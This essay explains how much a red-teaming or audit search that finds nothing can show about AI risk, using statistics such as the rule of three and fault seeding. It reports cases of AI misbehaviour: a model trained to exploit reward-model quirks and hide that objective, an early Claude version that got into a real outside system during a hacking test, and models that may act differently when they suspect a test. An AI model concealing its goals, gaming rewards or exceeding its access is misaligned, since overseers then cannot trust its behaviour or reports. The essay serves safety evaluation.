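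## How much a search that finds nothing can show

Most exercises will not find anything important enough to need these checks. A null result, in which an exercise finds nothing of the kind it was looking for, can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the searchers missed it, or that nobody created the conditions in which it would appear. A company about to release a model has an incentive to prefer the first explanation.

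Statisticians, biologists and software testers have dealt with similar problems for decades, and AI testers can borrow some of their methods, though the results will be rough. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities discussed by more than a hundred specialists, describes quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open research area.

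### Three hundred quiet sessions

Suppose a team holds 300 sessions with a model and finds no dangerous use outside its list (the numbers are invented). If such a use appeared in a proportion p of sessions, the chance of seeing none in 300 sessions would be (1 − p)^300. That chance is about 5% when p is 1%.

Under statisticians' rule of three, a search of n independent sessions that finds nothing puts the rate at no more than about 3/n, at 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) For 300 sessions, that limit is about 1%. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were 1% or more, 300 sessions would find nothing at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%, because that chance also depends on how likely the danger was before anyone looked.

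A rate of 1% would produce 10,000 cases in a million sessions, and a popular model has far more sessions than that. To lower the limit to one case in a million, the team would need three million sessions without a case. A limit of 1% may be good enough for a reversible harm, but it provides almost no reassurance about a catastrophic one.

The rule also assumes the sessions are independent. If ten people hold thirty sessions each, and what matters is whether a person would ever think of the use, the team has run ten trials rather than 300. Ten people could all miss a use that about a quarter of the population would think of.

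It assumes, too, that someone notices the use when it appears. If reviewers catch only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 2%.

### Finds that turned up only once

A search that finds nothing serious has usually found many minor things, which give some information about what it missed. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed a way to use this information while breaking codes in the Second World War.

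Suppose reviewers sort 400 recorded finds into kinds, and 36 of the finds are the only example of their kind (these numbers are also invented). The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next find will be a new kind is 36/400, or 9%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 400 finds at random and treating it as the next one. It would be a new kind only if no other find of its kind remained, which is true of 36 of them.

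This can help an organisation decide when to stop searching. If each find costs £500 to produce and check, the next new kind of use will cost about £5,600. The organisation might reasonably spend that money on a different team.

The estimate depends heavily on how reviewers sort the finds. If they decide that 24 of the 36 are variants of more common kinds, only 12 remain and the estimated chance drops to 3%. Reviewers should therefore settle the sorting rules before they count, preferably without knowing which answer the company wants.

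A 9% chance of finding something new also doesn't show how many kinds of use remain undiscovered or how bad they are. There could be one fairly common kind or hundreds of very rare ones. The estimate applies only to more searching of the same sort, so a new team or a better scaffold needs a new count.

### What two teams have in common

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Organisers can estimate the number of uses of a model in the same way, by having two teams search it separately and counting how many uses both teams find.

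Suppose one team finds 20 dangerous uses, the other finds 15, and six uses are on both lists (invented numbers). The first team found six of the second team's 15, or 40%. If it found 40% of everything, its 20 finds imply a total of 50:

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together the teams found 29 different uses (20 + 15 − 6), so an estimated 21 remain unseen.

Because the two teams found so few of the same uses, chance has a large effect on the estimate. An overlap of four would have given an estimate of 75, and an overlap of nine about 33. The more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the second team is no more likely to find a use the first team found than any other use.

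Teams with the same briefing will probably break that assumption. Suppose there really are 50 dangerous uses, but both teams received the same list of categories, which covers only 25 of them. Both teams search inside those categories. The first again finds 20 uses and the second 15, but now they are drawing from a pool of 25, so they can expect 12 in common. The estimate becomes

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

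The teams found 23 different uses and missed 27, but the organisers conclude that only two remain. Neither team looked where the other 25 are, because both worked from the same list, and this made a poor search look almost complete. The estimate is correct for the categories on the list, but the organisers wanted to know about dangers outside it.

The opposite error occurs if organisers send one team to look at fraud and the other at biology. The teams' findings will overlap little, so the estimate will be far too high. If there is no overlap, the formula requires dividing by zero.

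A trial that compares open briefs with lists, like the hypothetical one with six teams, could show how much the briefing affects the estimate. Organisers could make the estimate for two teams with the same list, then for one team with the list and one without. If the estimate is 25 uses for the first pair and 50 for the second, they should distrust the first estimate, although even the second pair may share assumptions from working in the same industry.

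### Planting something to find

A null result is more convincing if the same searchers have just found something that was known to be there. Software teams check their testers this way by seeding, which means adding faults to a program on purpose and counting how many the testers catch.

Suppose a manager plants 20 faults in a program, and the testers find 15 of them along with 30 real ones. They caught 75% of the planted faults, so if they caught the same share of the real ones, the program had 40 real faults and 10 remain. The arithmetic is the same as for two teams, with the manager counted as one team.

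This works only if planted and real faults are equally hard to find. If the testers caught only 30% of the real faults, the program had 100 and 70 remain. People who plant faults tend to choose kinds they already know, which are probably easier to find than kinds nobody has thought of.

Seeding is especially useful when the testers find nothing real. Suppose they catch 75% of the planted dangers and find no others. If one real danger existed and was equally hard to find, they would have had a 25% chance of missing it. The chance of missing all of them falls to about 6% for two such dangers and less than 2% for three. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against three or more hidden dangers of that difficulty, but weak evidence against one.

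With an AI model, organisers can plant odd events in the transcripts to test the people who read them, or train an odd tendency into the model itself to test the whole team. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried the second approach in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They started from a common training method in which a second model, the reward model, scores answers and the main model learns to produce high-scoring ones. Reward models have quirks, and the researchers trained a language model to exploit them, partly by using invented documents that described the quirks. One quirk was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to admit what it was doing.

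Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included conversations designed to make the model reveal the objective, searches of the training data, and tools that show which concepts are active inside the model. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not find the objective.

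The fourth team's failure is at least as useful as the successes. Outside testers often have no more access than that team did, and if it had been the only team, it would have honestly reported finding no hidden objective. But one team is too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. In later work, when they already knew the answer, the researchers found that the model revealed much more if they got it to write the user's side of the conversation. So the objective could be found even with restricted access, but the team had not found a technique that worked.

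The game was also easier than a real investigation in some ways. The teams had been asked to find something hidden. The researchers had created the objective with documents that described it, so a search of the training data could lead straight to the explanation. There might be no such documents for a tendency that arose by accident.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents. According to *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and combining many investigations raised this to 42%. One such agent's failure to find an objective would therefore be very weak evidence that none exists.

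### A search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for break-ins during its hacking tests is a real example of both a missed case and an accidental seeding test. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the set in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to a real outside system in January.

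No calculation based on the first 141,000 transcripts would have revealed this incident, because it was recorded outside them. The company was wrong about which transcripts to search.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

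Finding all four known incidents again is reassuring, since they served as planted cases without anyone having to invent them. But with only four, a search that catches just 47% of such incidents would still find them all about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the search might be missing as many as half. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, because staff knew what they looked like when they designed the search. This is still much better evidence than the first search provided. Anthropic could improve it with little effort by hiding a hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and running the search again.

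### Forecasting what the test never showed

The rule of three counts every session that finds nothing the same way, even though some come closer than others to finding a problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses these near misses to predict behaviour that never appeared in the test.

A language model generates words partly at random, so the same question can produce a safe answer a thousand times and then a dangerous one. For each question, the researchers estimate the probability of a specified behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the text to appear. For broader behaviour, they can estimate it by asking the same question many times.

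They then look at the questions with the highest probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score,

score = −log(−log p)

which stretches out the differences between very small probabilities. According to a branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as floods, the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If the researchers plot the logarithm of the share of questions above each score, the points at the top end should fall roughly on a straight line. They fit the line to the highest scores in the test and extend it to the much larger number of questions that real users will ask.

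The table shows how this could work in an invented test of 1,000 questions. The first two rows come from the test, and the rest come from extending the line.

| Share of questions with a score at least this high | Score | Chance of the behaviour each time someone asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
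| 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

If the testers ask each of their 1,000 questions once, they will almost certainly not see the behaviour. But they should expect a million questions from users to include about one that produces it nearly a fifth of the times it is asked, and anyone who finds that question can ask it again.

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and taking actions to gain power, then checked the forecasts against much larger sets of questions, up to a thousand times the size of the test. In 86% of their forecasts for the worst question, the predicted risk was within a factor of ten of the true risk. That accuracy is enough to tell a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-hundred problem, but too rough to support a decision when the forecast is close to the acceptable limit.

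The choice of curve also matters. The researchers compared their straight-line method with one that assumed a log-normal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The log-normal method moderately underestimated the most extreme questions, so it enormously underestimated how often they would occur. Testers using it on the same data would have been far too confident.

The method has two limits for discovery. It works only if real users' questions resemble the test questions, and an attacker who works out a new approach after release will ask questions unlike any in the test. Researchers also have to name a behaviour, such as giving a recipe for a particular chemical, before they can estimate its probability, so they can't forecast a use that nobody has described. The method is therefore best used after an open-ended search, when a team has seen something once and wants to know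 how often it will happen among millions of users.

### Why METR agreed with a conclusion and rejected its evidence

An evaluator can accept that a risk is low without thinking that a search has shown it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency (the numbers here are invented), and a search then finds nothing. If the search would catch such a tendency 75% of the time, the evaluator's estimate should fall to about 1.3%. If it would catch the tendency only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 4%. The evaluator might call the risk low in both cases, but in the second, almost all of that confidence came from before the search.

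Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this general kind about misalignment, meaning that a model has aims or tendencies its developer did not intend. One of the report's eight main claims is that severe, unknown misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". This claim rests partly on experience with earlier models and partly on the company's own alignment assessment. Another claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, which in effect means that its list of ways things could go wrong is long enough.

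The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some forms of misalignment may appear only in particular circumstances and be harder to find than expected. Either would make a null result less informative. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass 300 sessions or 300,000, because every session would miss the problem for the same reason.

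In October, METR published an outside assessment of this argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

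The reviewers' position is consistent, because if a model could not carry out a catastrophic plan, it matters less whether anyone can identify its goals. But this reassurance lasts only until the models improve, whereas a search that could reliably detect misalignment would still be useful for the next model. The reviewers agreed because of limited ability, so they were in effect warning that the same report about a more capable model might not persuade them.

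Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not run their own search. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but the reviewers say that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The review is therefore good evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument, but weaker evidence about the models.

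METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models could automate research and development. The report's evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

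A lack of reports from millions of users is also a null result, from a search they carried out without meaning to. METR (2026) gave such evidence some weight in its review of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of its users or developer. METR would have been less confident that the risk was low if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents.

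This is reasonable for common and obvious problems, which would probably have come to light, but much less helpful for problems that people don't notice. An early version of the same model had already got into a real outside system in January, and Anthropic did not find out until August. That happened during a hacking test without the usual safeguards, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use. But it shows that an incident can go unnoticed for months even when the company has the transcript.

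METR had much more to work with for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic provided a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Both can be true, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low. A reader who saw only that METR agreed the risk was low in all these reviews would miss the most important difference between them.

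### What no session contained

All of these methods estimate what more searching of a similar kind would find. They don't cover uses that need people, tools or circumstances absent from every session, because no session could have revealed those uses.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose the 300 quiet sessions represent 98% of the ways people will use a model, and the other 2% involve conditions that no session included (the numbers are invented). The team has a limit of about 1% for the first group and no limit at all for the second. In the worst case, every session in the second group leads to harm, so the overall limit is

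0.98 × 1% + 2% ≈ 3%

With three million quiet sessions, the first part would almost disappear, but the limit would still be 2%. The team could lower that limit only by trying some of the missing conditions. In practice, the team won't know the 2% either, because estimating that share requires knowing which conditions are missing.

OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 illustrate how little a search can show about conditions it didn't include. A thousand sessions with isolated agents and no misbehavior would have set an upper limit of about 0.3% on how often such an agent misbehaves, but would have shown almost nothing about what some 1,200 agents would do once they shared a message board. Likewise, the US Navy probably would not have predicted the kamikaze campaign by playing another fifty war games with the same assumptions about Japan.

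Organisers can at least publish the conditions along with the result. For the invented search, an honest statement might be:

> Thirty people held 300 sessions and found no serious use outside the list dated 10 February. They used one agent at a time, with a browser and a command line, for up to eight hours. Reviewers caught 15 of 20 planted events. No session included several agents working together, a language other than English, or anyone who works in banking, insurance or public benefits.

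The last sentence is the most useful to whoever plans the next search. It is also the hardest to write, because organisers can list only the gaps they notice, so they should ask people who took no part in the exercise to read the record and add to it. A benefits lawyer, for example, may point out within minutes that no session included a forged medical certificate.
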